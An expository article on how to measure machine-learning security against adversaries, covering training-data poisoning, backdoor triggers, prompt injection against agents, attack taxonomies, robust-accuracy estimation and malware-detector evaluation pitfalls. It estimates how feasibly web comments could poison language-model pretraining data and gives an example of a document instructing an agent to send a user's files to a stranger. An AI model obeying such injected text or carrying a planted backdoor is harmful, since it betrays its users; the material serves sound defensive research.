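# Measuring the security of machine learning on untrusted data: experimental methods

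## How adversaries reach the data that machines learn from

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies how learning systems behave when someone is trying to make them fail. A learning system is software that gets its behaviour from examples. To build a spam filter, for instance, a programmer collects messages that people have already sorted and runs an algorithm that finds a rule to fit them, rather than writing the rule by hand. Virus detectors, image recognition and the language models behind chatbots also learn from examples. Outsiders can influence these systems through the examples, which often come from people the developers have never met. Data is untrusted when someone with an interest in harming the system could have written or altered it.

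Developers normally split their examples into a training set and a test set. The algorithm searches for a rule that makes few mistakes on the training set. The developers then run that rule on the test set, which played no role in training, and count the correct answers. In *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), training picks the function f that minimises Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f). Here x is an example, y is its correct label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, summed over the training set. The term ρ(f) measures how complicated the rule is, and λ sets how much weight that complexity gets, to discourage rules that merely memorise the examples.

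The formula covers only past mail. Developers can rely on it for future mail under what Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption, which is that the training data and the data the system will later run on come from the same probability distribution. A distribution assigns each possible message and label a chance of turning up. Even without an attacker, the assumption may not hold exactly, since people adopt new slang and shops change their advertising. An attacker does more damage by choosing changes that produce errors, so a system that copes well with gradual drift may still fail under attack. Barreno and colleagues regard learning when this assumption is broken as the crux of the security problem.

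### Three points of entry

Gmail's users, who include spammers, help train its spam filter when they correct its mistakes. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes advanced spammer groups that reported huge quantities of their own spam as "not spam", and documents at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Each report is a training example with a false label, and enough of them would move the filter's boundary between good and bad mail in the spammers' favour. The post gives no figure for how far the filter moved. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research team, calls the tactic model skewing. The general term for changing what a system learns by altering its training data is *poisoning*.

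Language models are much more exposed to attackers because developers train them on collections of text too large for anyone to read through, and most of that text comes from crawls of the public web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could get text into such a collection by posting comments on other people's web pages, and they estimated the probability of each step. They detected comments on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. To avoid altering live websites, they replaced existing comments in the saved copies with short question-and-answer pairs, then processed the pages with tools that developers of open language models use. The planted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases. Of the pages that remained,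 5.5% passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.0013, so an attacker's comment could get through these steps on about 0.13% of crawled pages.

That share is not negligible, given that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection. An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the final collection must try n/p pages, where p is the probability of inclusion. For 250 documents, a number that Graf and colleagues take from earlier poisoning experiments, this comes to roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The estimate probably overstates the attacker's chances, because its first factor counts every page with comments as one where the attacker's comment would appear and stay, and moderators would remove some. The same researchers also examined automatically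 placed advertisements, which put a stranger's words on a page too, but the advertising text did not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract, so this route would not get poisoned text into the training data.

Poisoning does not always make a system visibly worse. In a talk included in *Security of Machine Learning*, the report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues on a July 2022 seminar, Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor distinguish three kinds of poisoning. The first is meant to raise the error rate in general, the second to cause errors on a few chosen inputs, and the third to cause errors only when an input carries a particular pattern. For the third kind, the attacker adds training examples that carry the pattern, all labelled with a class of the attacker's choice. The model learns to associate the pattern with that class, so it later misclassifies any input that carries the pattern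 and handles everything else correctly. This planted behaviour is called a *backdoor*, and the pattern is its *trigger*. In images the trigger can be too faint to notice, and in text, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), it can be a word, a sentence or a style of writing.

The third point of entry is the input a system receives after training. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can send mail, edit files or run programs. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document from outside, and a line in the document tells the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. The user's request and the document both reach the model as text, and the model may follow the document's instruction. This is called *prompt injection*, in which content that a language model reads carries instructions its user did not give. It is one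 of the *test-time attacks*, an older and broader class also called evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and crafts the input to the finished system. In an email example from Bursztein, a spammer noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical message parts, and filled an invisible first part with the addresses of reputable websites to influence the spam filter.

Poisoning and prompt injection can aim at the same harm. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments on poisoned web text whose effect is meant to survive all of an agent's later training and make the deployed agent take an action. For the defender, the two attacks differ most in the clean-up. Deleting a malicious document stops agents from reading the injected instruction again, but a poisoned model keeps its planted behaviour after the web page is gone. Graf and colleagues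 warn that the remedy may be to train a new model from scratch.

### A taxonomy of attacks

Attackers who enter at the same point can have different goals. The classification still in use comes from Barreno and colleagues, who asked how to evaluate a learning system and decide whether it meets security requirements. They followed the usual practice in computer security, where an analyst first determines the classes of attack, then evaluates how well the system resists each one, then strengthens the system. Their taxonomy provides the first step by classifying attacks along three axes.

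The first axis is influence. A *causative* attack uses control over training data, while an *exploratory* attack exploits errors in the trained system. The second axis is the kind of security violation. An attack on *integrity* gets something harmful past the system, and an attack on *availability* stops legitimate use. The last axis, specificity, runs from *targeted* attacks on a particular input to *indiscriminate* attacks, which succeed with any input in a broad class. Barreno and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a spam filter.

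| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | The spammer sends harmless messages built from the words of a coming campaign. After retraining on them, the filter lets the campaign through. | The attacker mixes ordinary words into spam. After retraining, the filter blocks normal mail. |
| **Exploratory** | The spammer misspells or rewords a message until the filter lets it through. | The attacker forges the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, and bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. |

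Each cell has a targeted and an indiscriminate version, which makes eight classes. A spammer who needs to deliver one particular message is running a targeted attack. The attack is indiscriminate, and easier, if any of a hundred variants would do. The bottom right cell is the weakest part of the scheme. The forged-sender attack hardly involves the learning algorithm, and Barreno and colleagues concede that attacks of this class on learning components are uncommon, probably because an attacker who cannot influence the training data has simpler ways to shut a service down.

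A year later, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added a third violation, *privacy*, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to learn something confidential, such as whether a certain person's record was among the training examples. This brings the number of attack classes to twelve. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, treats "causative" and "exploratory" as the earlier names for poisoning and evasion. The terms match for attacks that cause errors, but a privacy attack that queries a model to extract confidential information is exploratory and is not evasion.

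The Gmail reports fall under causative attacks on integrity. The document that misleads an agent is an exploratory attack, but it is harder to classify as an attack on integrity or availability. Barreno and colleagues defined those terms for a classifier with two answers, where a violation is normally either a false negative, which lets a harmful input pass, or a false positive, which blocks a harmless one. An agent that forwards a private file has made neither error. Testers must therefore first define what counts as a violation for such a system, and their definitions may differ.

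Barreno and colleagues also modeled the contest as a game in which the attacker has the advantage of moving after the defender. The defender chooses a learning procedure H. The attacker then chooses a procedure for shaping the distribution of later inputs and, if the attack is causative, another for shaping the training distribution. A training set X is drawn from the training distribution, and training yields the classifier f = H(X). The attacker's procedure for later inputs may use whatever the attacker knows of X and f. The evaluation inputs are then drawn, and the score is the total cost of the classifier's answers on them, Σ C(x, f(x), y). The data on which f will run can thus depend on f itself, which the stationarity assumption rules out.

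### What two workshops found missing

An analyst can use a taxonomy to decide which attacks to try, but not to determine how much resistance is enough or to compare the resistance of different systems. Barreno and colleagues tried their taxonomy on a real spam filter, SpamBayes, by poisoning its training mail, and Laskov and Kloft extended the taxonomy into a framework for quantitative evaluation. These were early steps by a few groups. In September 2012, many of the people involved met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars.

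The summary of that meeting, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012), records a general unease about using machine learning in security applications. Participants saw a need to properly characterise a security objective for learning and to have benchmarks for assessing an algorithm's security. Without an agreed objective, a researcher who reports that a filter "resists attack" has not said what would count as failure. The workshop's manifesto (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013, in *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*) added that there had been little research on learning techniques that provably resist attack.

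Ten years later, after deep neural networks had transformed the field and researchers had published many papers on attacking them, Biggio and colleagues convened another Dagstuhl seminar. One reason they gave was that no comprehensive theory or design methodology was known for the security of machine learning. They wrote this before the discussions, but the working groups found little to contradict it. Researchers had plenty of benchmarks by then, but one group complained that most evaluations used standard image collections such as CIFAR and MNIST, which are far removed from the systems that companies deploy, and that attractive targets such as finance were under-investigated. Commercial systems are mostly closed to researchers, and owners soon repair published weaknesses, after which nobody can repeat the experiment.

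Another group discussed how to measure the effort an attack takes, reasoning that in practice it seldom matters whether an attacker with unlimited time could succeed. They knew of no standard measure, but agreed that the average or median number of queries (inputs the attacker must submit before one works) would be useful in most settings. This measure suits test-time attacks, but it has no obvious counterpart for an attacker who posts comments and waits for a crawler to collect them. There was also little evidence about real attackers. Kathrin Grosse presented interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139 people, which revealed real cases of both poisoning and evasion, though neither seemed frequent at the time.

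Without a theory, researchers could still experiment. Biggio and Roli describe a cycle in which designers model an adversary, simulate the attack and evaluate its impact before a real adversary attacks. To turn this cycle into a measurement, the experimenter specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers, then makes a controlled change to the data and holds everything else fixed, so that any difference in the system's behaviour has a known cause. The experimenter searches for the most damaging change within the attacker's limits, because the effect of an arbitrary change is a poor guide to what an opponent who is free to choose could do. The experimenter then measures an outcome, such as the share of spam that gets through, and uses it to draw an inference about attacks that nobody has yet tried.

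## Why a test of accuracy does not measure security

Developers test almost every learning system by counting its correct answers on a test set. This test is easy to run and its statistics are well understood, but the score only estimates how often the system is right on inputs that arrive by chance. An adversary chooses inputs deliberately, so a high score can be falsely reassuring about security.

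### The ordinary estimate

The accuracy of a classifier f is the probability p that f correctly classifies a new input drawn at random from the distribution on which it will run. Developers cannot observe p directly, so they estimate it with p̂, the fraction of n test examples that f classifies correctly. The standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), estimates how much p̂ typically varies from one sample of n examples to another.

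Suppose a spam filter sorts 9,500 of 10,000 held-out messages correctly. Then p̂ is 0.95 and the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.0022. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so here it is 95% plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. If the developers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain p.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Tests of language models often contain groups of related questions, and a model that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors which allow for such groups can be more than three times as large as the simple ones. Tripling the error would widen the interval above to about ±1.3 points. Many published comparisons give no estimate of error. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses one public ranking of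 language models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

Better statistics can fix those faults but not the stationarity assumption, which a spammer breaks by reacting to the filter. The filter in the example misjudged 500 messages, some of them spam. If a spammer finds one spam message that gets through and sends it a million times, the filter blocks none of those copies. The 95% estimate was correct for the mail the developers tested it on. A test set a hundred times larger would have narrowed the interval to ±0.04 points, but the estimate still would not describe the mail the filter now receives.

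Cross-validation has the same fault. In k-fold cross-validation, developers split their data into k parts, train k times, each time testing on a different part left out of training, and average the k scores. Bootstrapping instead draws new samples at random from the same data. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) point out that both methods only resample data the developers have already collected, so every training and test set ideally follows the same distribution as that data. None of these sets can contain the message that a spammer will write next month in response to the filter. They conclude that, to evaluate security, designers must alter the training or test data as the attacker would.

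### Two worst-case quantities

An experiment on security therefore needs a different estimand, meaning the true quantity that the result is supposed to estimate. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give two common choices for test-time attacks. The first builds on the ordinary average loss, E[ℓ(y, f(x))], where ℓ is again the penalty for a wrong answer and E denotes the average over inputs x with correct labels y. It puts a maximum inside the average:

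E[ max ℓ(y, f(x′)) ], over all x′ with d(x, x′) < ε

Here x′ is an altered version of x, d measures the distance between the two, and ε is the attacker's budget. For each input, the attacker picks the change within the budget that causes the largest loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this quantity is the share of inputs on which some permitted change produces an error. One minus this share is the *robust accuracy*, which can never exceed ordinary accuracy because the attacker may also leave the input unchanged.

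The second quantity has no fixed budget and asks how far the attacker must go:

E[ min d(x, x′) ], over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y

One measure of security is the average size of the smallest change that causes an error, where a higher value is better. But two models with the same average can differ in how often a given attacker succeeds. Suppose one model fails after a change of size 1 on half its inputs and size 9 on the rest, while another always fails at size 5, so both average 5. An attacker limited to changes of size 2 defeats the first model on half the inputs and the second on none. If the limit is 6, the attacker still defeats the first on half the inputs but now defeats the second on all of them. Carlini and colleagues also allow the median in place of the mean, but neither number alone shows how the failures are spread across different sizes of change.

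Both formulas are only partly worst-case, because they take the maximum or minimum for each input separately and then average over ordinary inputs. A model with a robust accuracy of 70% classifies 70% of those inputs correctly under every permitted change. An attacker who can also choose the starting input will choose one from the other 30%.

### Searching instead of sampling

To estimate ordinary accuracy, a tester runs the model once on each sampled input. To measure the worst case, the tester must find the most damaging of all permitted changes to each input, and there are far too many to try. An image in the CIFAR-10 collection has 3,072 colour values. A common limit allows each value to change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. This gives up to 17 possibilities per value and up to 17 to the power of 3,072 for the image, a number with 3,780 digits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko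 and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

Testing on randomly damaged images does not measure security either. RobustBench, a set of public rankings that Croce and colleagues maintain, includes a test with common corruptions that can occur naturally. An image model with ordinary training scores 94.78% on clean images and 73.46% on corrupted ones. The second figure is a useful measure of how the model performs in bad conditions, but it is another average, because nobody chose the damage to fool this model.

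Testers run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a damaging change to an input. Finding one proves that the model fails on that input. If the attack finds none, either no such change exists or the search missed it. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and the estimated size of the smallest successful change is too high whenever the search misses a smaller one. Unlike sampling error, which can go in either direction and whose size testers can calculate, the error from a weak search always makes the model look safer than it is, and no formula gives its size.

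This error can be large. Croce and colleagues examined a model whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. On 10,000 images, the sampling error of that figure would be about one point, but a standard set of four attacks reduced the accuracy to 18.5%. The last of the four was a random search, and when they restarted it 30 times instead of running it once, the accuracy fell to 7.4%, which is still only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. Later revisions to the top of the RobustBench ranking have been much smaller. The second-place entry scored 75.28% under the standard attacks and 73.10% under a stronger one, which put it behind a model at 73.71%.

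A failed search for a damaging change is still some evidence that none exists, and its weight depends on s, the probability that the search would succeed if such a change existed. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that no such change exists by 1/(1 − s). This factor is 10 when s is 0.9, but only about 1.1 when s is 0.1. Nobody knows s for a new defence. Carlini and colleagues stress that researchers tuned the existing attacks against older defences, so these attacks may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. They want testers to design attacks for the specific defence, which raises s but does not reveal its value. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues find that such bounds are often far below a model's actual robustness.

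### Rare faults and hidden triggers

Random testing also often misses faults that random inputs rarely trigger. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion inputs. If a tester tries a million random inputs on the second system, the chance of seeing a failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or just under 0.1%. In about 999 of every thousand such tests, both systems would get a perfect score. The tester would need about three billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

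An engineer who worries only about accidents might accept one failure in a billion. But that rate measures how often the bad input occurs by chance. An attacker who knows the input can submit it every time, which raises the failure rate to 100%. Testers therefore have a practical reason to search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. Carlini and colleagues add that this also helps guard against accidents, since a system that withstands a powerful and determined adversary is unlikely to fail through bad luck.

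Backdoors are the extreme case, because a backdoored model can pass an accuracy test of any size. Developers who do not know of the trigger have no reason to include it in their test set. If no test input carries the trigger, the model scores exactly as well as a clean model that gives the same answers on trigger-free inputs, however badly it does on inputs with the trigger. Even if the trigger occurs naturally in one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing it. If it did, the single wrong answer would lower the score by 0.01 points, which is well within an interval of ±0.4.

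A backdoor can even raise the model's test score. Developers often draw the test set from the same collection as the training set. If an attacker has poisoned that collection, some test items carry both the trigger and the attacker's false label. The backdoored model answers with the false label, and the scoring program marks it correct. A search over small changes to clean test inputs may also miss the trigger, which may lie outside the range of changes searched.

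### Inflated scores in security research

In security research, accuracy estimates are often wrong even for the average case. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) identifies ten common pitfalls in building and testing systems such as malware detectors.

| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sampling bias | The data does not represent the real problem |
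| | Label inaccuracy | Some of the "correct" answers are wrong or change later |
| Training | Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice |
| | Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut unrelated to security |
| | Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test set |
| Evaluation | Inappropriate baseline | The comparison omits simpler or competing methods |
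| | Inappropriate measures | The chosen score hides failures that matter in use |
| | Base rate fallacy | Researchers forget how rare attacks are when they read the score |
| Deployment | Lab-only evaluation | Nobody examines the system under realistic conditions |
| | Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the learning system itself |

Arp and colleagues then checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years, with two reviewers for each paper and a third to settle disputes. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances. Arp and colleagues picked the papers to cover a range of topics rather than at random, so the percentages are not precise estimates for the whole field. All 49 authors who answered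 a survey agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall.

One of their experiments shows how poorly accuracy can measure security. They trained a well-known Android malware detector, Drebin, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps that also came from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malware that the detector caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so it missed about four times as many malicious apps. In the first experiment, one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so the detector had partly learned to tell the markets apart. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) later tested a more extreme case. They trained detectors on harmless and malicious apps from different markets,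 then swapped the markets in the test, and Drebin's score fell from 0.90 to 0.08.

That score is F1, the usual measure in malware research. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malware that raises an alarm. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect detector scores 1.

Another common fault is to train on data newer than the test data. Malware comes in families of closely related programs. When researchers split several years of apps at random, the training set is likely to include members of almost every family in the test set, whereas a detector in real use meets families that did not exist when it was trained. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. Under ten-fold cross-validation, the detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid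 had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

The proportion of malware in the test set matters as much. Pendlebury and colleagues also trained MaMaDroid on a set that was 90% malware. On later apps, its F1 was 0.96 when 90% of the test set was malware, but 0.30 when the share was 10%, closer to the real proportion on Android. They therefore set three conditions for a fair test: all training data must predate the test data, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same periods, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

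Later checks support the finding about time. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version by partly the same team, used 259,230 apps from five years. Drebin fell from 0.85 to 0.47, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, fell from 0.84 to 0.36. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) trained six kinds of detector on apps from 2013. Using features of the program files, the detectors scored about 0.9 on apps from 2014, about 0.4 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and about 0.3 on apps from 2018 to 2025, with wide variation between years. Part of this drop occurs because the detectors were never updated. When Kamol and colleagues retrained one system every month with 400 newly labelled apps, it kept an F1 of 0.87 in the middle period and 0.71 in the last.

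Any claim about future performance therefore requires putting the data in time order, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) states, but doing so does not guarantee a stable result. Chow and colleagues tested five detectors on two collections that both met the three conditions, and all five did better on one than on the other. The choice of year also mattered. On one collection, the detector MalScan averaged 0.42 over 2016 after training on 2015, and 0.83 over 2018 after training on 2017. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend averaging over several splits.

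Even a well-designed test of this kind measures a detector's average performance on existing malware, and most of the people who wrote that malware were probably not trying to evade that particular detector. Attackers also do not cause all of the decline. Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps drifted more than those of malware, as Android and programmers' habits changed.

Language models make it harder to keep test data out of training, because their developers seldom disclose what the training data contained. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of the nine pitfalls they checked for in every paper. To measure the effect of this leakage, they added 20% of a test set to the models' fine-tuning data, which raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11.

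### What accuracy testing is still for

A spam filter that blocks every message lets no spam through, so a defence's results on attacks mean little without results on normal use. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report accuracy on clean data for this reason. They note that any loss of this accuracy may be too much when attacks are unlikely and their consequences mild.

Defending a model can substantially reduce its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on images that have not been attacked. The most common defence for image models is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the image collection and the attacker's budget. About half of the comparisons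 used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. The paper also found that researchers rarely report this loss.

On the most studied benchmark, the defences lowered accuracy on unattacked images by an average of 7.6 points, and the defended models had an average robust accuracy of 53.4%. If an undefended model fails on every attacked image and all errors are equally harmful, a defence with these averages reduces total harm only when attacks make up more than 7.6 / (7.6 + 53.4) of the inputs, or about one in eight. If an error under attack is instead a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one in 700. The true thresholds may be higher, because the 53.4% comes from a search for successful attacks and is therefore an upper bound.

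Detectors can also raise too many false alarms. Arp and colleagues describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs. If there are 100 harmless inputs for every attack, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate on the same data, so developers need to report the false-alarm rate separately. For systems that can refuse an input, Carlini and colleagues recommend showing how clean accuracy changes as the refusal threshold becomes stricter.

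The ordinary estimate works for the false-alarm rate because most people who send harmless inputs are not trying to set off the alarm. If 1% of 10,000 harmless inputs set it off, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.2 percentage points, and it remains valid as long as normal use stays much the same. The estimate fails when an attacker wants legitimate inputs blocked, as when someone poisons a spam filter by adding spam full of ordinary words to its training data. The false-alarm rate then also depends on the attacker's choices, so estimating it requires a search over possible attacks.

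## Specifying the attacker and varying the attack's strength

Testers must decide which attacks count before they can search for the most damaging one. An attacker without limits always wins, for example by rewriting the classifier's parameters. A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because nobody can test a claim of security without one. The claim "this filter resists attack" is trivially false if it covers every conceivable attack, and no experiment can refute it if the developers may dismiss each successful attack as one they never had in mind.

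Once developers have stated a threat model, only attacks within it can refute their claim. Suppose they claim that changing an image by a Euclidean length of up to 1.5 cannot fool their classifier. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's colour values, which range from 0 to 1. A critic then finds altered images that fool the classifier, with no value changed by more than 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing them all by 0.1 gives a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is far above the claimed limit. Carlini and colleagues, who use these two limits as their example, call such a finding important and useful because the defence may be of little use in practice, but the finding does not break the defence. They also ask developers who claim security to choose limits that realistically describe some adversary.

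### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

Biggio and colleagues developed a security evaluation framework that turns a threat model into data for testing a classifier. They assume a rational attacker, whom the tester describes in four steps.

The *goal* is a quantity that the attacker tries to maximise or minimise, such as the share of spam that gets through. The tester derives it from the type of violation and how targeted the attack is, as in the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues.

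To specify the attacker's *knowledge*, the tester states which of these the attacker knows: the training data, the features (the input properties the classifier uses), the learning algorithm and the form of its decision rule, and the rule's learned parameters. The tester also states whether the attacker receives feedback, such as the classifier's answers to trial inputs.

To describe the attacker's *capability*, the tester states whether the attacker can reach the training data or only later inputs, whether the attack changes the proportions of the classes, how many examples of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can alter and by how much. The limits on altering features must be realistic for the application, since some features only change together and a malicious program must still work after it is altered.

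The *strategy* is the attacker's best course of action given its goal, knowledge and capability. To define it, the tester specifies how the class proportions change, what fraction of each class the attacker alters, and how the features change. Biggio and colleagues worked through three applications.

| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint login | Network intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Get as much spam through as possible | Be accepted as one chosen user | Get as many intrusions through as possible |
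| **Knowledge** | Features, decision rule and parameters | The user's identity and the traits that the system checks | Features and type of classifier |
| **Capability** | Change up to n words in each spam message | Fake one trait, either face or fingerprint | Add traffic to the training data, up to half of the total |
| **Strategy** | Change the words that lower the spam score most | Present a perfect copy of the trait | Add harmless traffic with the same features as the later intrusions |

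### Building the data sets

The tester next needs training and test sets that reflect the strategy. Let Y be the class of an example (legitimate or malicious), X its features, and A a variable that is true if the attacker has altered the example. Biggio and colleagues write the distribution of the data under attack as

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) · p(A | Y) · p(X | Y, A)

To build a data set, a program repeatedly picks a class from p(Y), decides from p(A | Y) whether the attacker has altered the example, and then draws the example from a pool that matches both results. The unaltered examples come from the collected data, and the altered ones come from a simulated attack. If a tester wants 10,000 test messages, half of them spam, and assumes that the attacker alters 40% of the spam, the program will draw about 5,000 legitimate messages, 3,000 unaltered spam messages and 2,000 altered ones.

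The training and test sets each have their own version of the formula, so a tester can attack either or both. The stationarity assumption holds only for examples the attacker does not manipulate. Some poisoning attacks need a small change to the procedure, because the best poisoned example to add depends on the examples already in the training set. For these attacks, the program draws all the clean examples first and then creates the poisoned ones one at a time.

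### A spam filter from assumptions to result

For the spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 messages, in order of date, from a public collection called TREC 2007. They trained filters on the first 10,000 and tested them on the rest. They compared two learning algorithms, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features, which made eight filters. All eight compute a score

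g(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + w₀

where xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 if not, wᵢ is the weight that training gave to the word, and w₀ is a constant. A message with a negative score passes as legitimate.

The simulated spammer knows all the weights and may change up to n words in each message, either by inserting words typical of legitimate mail or by misspelling words typical of spam. For example, inserting a word with weight −1.5 and misspelling one with weight 1.2 lowers a message's score from 2.5 to −0.2, and the message gets through. Since the score is a sum, the spammer does best by making the largest reductions first. This gives the exact worst case, so the test avoids the error that a weak search introduces when testers attack neural networks.

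A spam filter's operators can catch more spam by lowering the score at which it blocks a message, but this also blocks more legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues therefore plotted the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked, and measured the area under this curve up to the point where the filter blocks 10% of legitimate mail. The best possible value is 0.1 and the worst is 0.

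Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, so a designer using only this test could have picked any of them. As n increased, their results fell at very different rates, and all reached zero between 30 and 50 changed words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every strength of attack, and choosing it would have sacrificed almost no performance without an attack. The experiment used a single collection of mail, and Biggio and colleagues accept that any result of this kind depends on the data.

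### What the attacker may be assumed not to know

Testers often assume that a spammer knows the exact weights of the filter, though few spammers do. They follow *Kerckhoffs' principle*, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Kerckhoffs set it out in an 1883 work on military cryptography. Carlini and colleagues apply it to learning systems and consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret. A test against a fully informed attacker also covers less informed ones, since they can do no better. A defence that holds against an uninformed attacker may fail once its details leak.

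Cryptographers keep only the key secret, and Carlini and colleagues allow learning systems a similar exception. The secret should be easy for its owner to replace after a leak and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system. Random numbers that a defence draws afresh for each input qualify, as long as the attacker is assumed to know their distribution. A fixed random vector that the defence adds to every output does not qualify, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can recover the vector by subtracting that from the observed output.

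By this standard, a spam filter's weights are a poor secret. The owner cannot really replace them, because retraining on similar mail would produce similar weights. A spammer with an account on the service can also learn about them by sending trial messages.

### The security evaluation curve

Biggio and colleagues reported the spam result as a *security evaluation curve*, a plot of performance against attack strength. Strength may be the number of changed words, the share of training data the attacker controls, or the size of a change to an image. At zero strength, the curve shows the ordinary test result.

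For test-time attacks on image classifiers, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the curve ρ(ε) as the share of test inputs whose smallest damaging change is larger than ε. The curve's height at a given budget ε is the robust accuracy for that budget. The area under the whole curve is the average size of the smallest damaging change, counting inputs the model already gets wrong as zero. The curve therefore gives both of the worst-case quantities that Carlini and colleagues defined. Plotting it need not take much more computation than measuring a single point, because an attack that looks for the smallest damaging change to each input yields the whole curve in one run. The tester only has to sort the inputs by the size of that change.

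Testing at a single attack strength can rank two systems wrongly if their curves cross. In their intrusion experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained a detector on 20,000 packets of normal network traffic and compared two values of a setting, γ, that controls how closely the detector fits individual packets. Without an attack, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01. But once packets added by the simulated attacker made up about 1% of the training data, the detector with γ = 0.5 had fallen behind. The detector with γ = 0.01 was almost unaffected until the attacker's share exceeded 30%. With the higher value, the detector learns a narrow peak around each training packet, including the attacker's, and later accepts intrusions that resemble the attacker's packets. γ = 0.5 is therefore the better choice only if an attacker cannot supply even 1% of the training data.

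*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed reporting the results of test-time attacks as curves over a range of attack budgets instead of at a single budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) plotted these curves for published models. Two of its CIFAR-10 classifiers had the same design, but one was trained on attacked images and the other to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss. The table gives the share of test images on which an attack caused an error.

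| Largest change to each colour value (scale of 0 to 255) | Trained on attacked images | Trained with a provable bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 38% | 43% |
| 4 steps | 68% | 57% |
| 8 steps | 92% | 73% |

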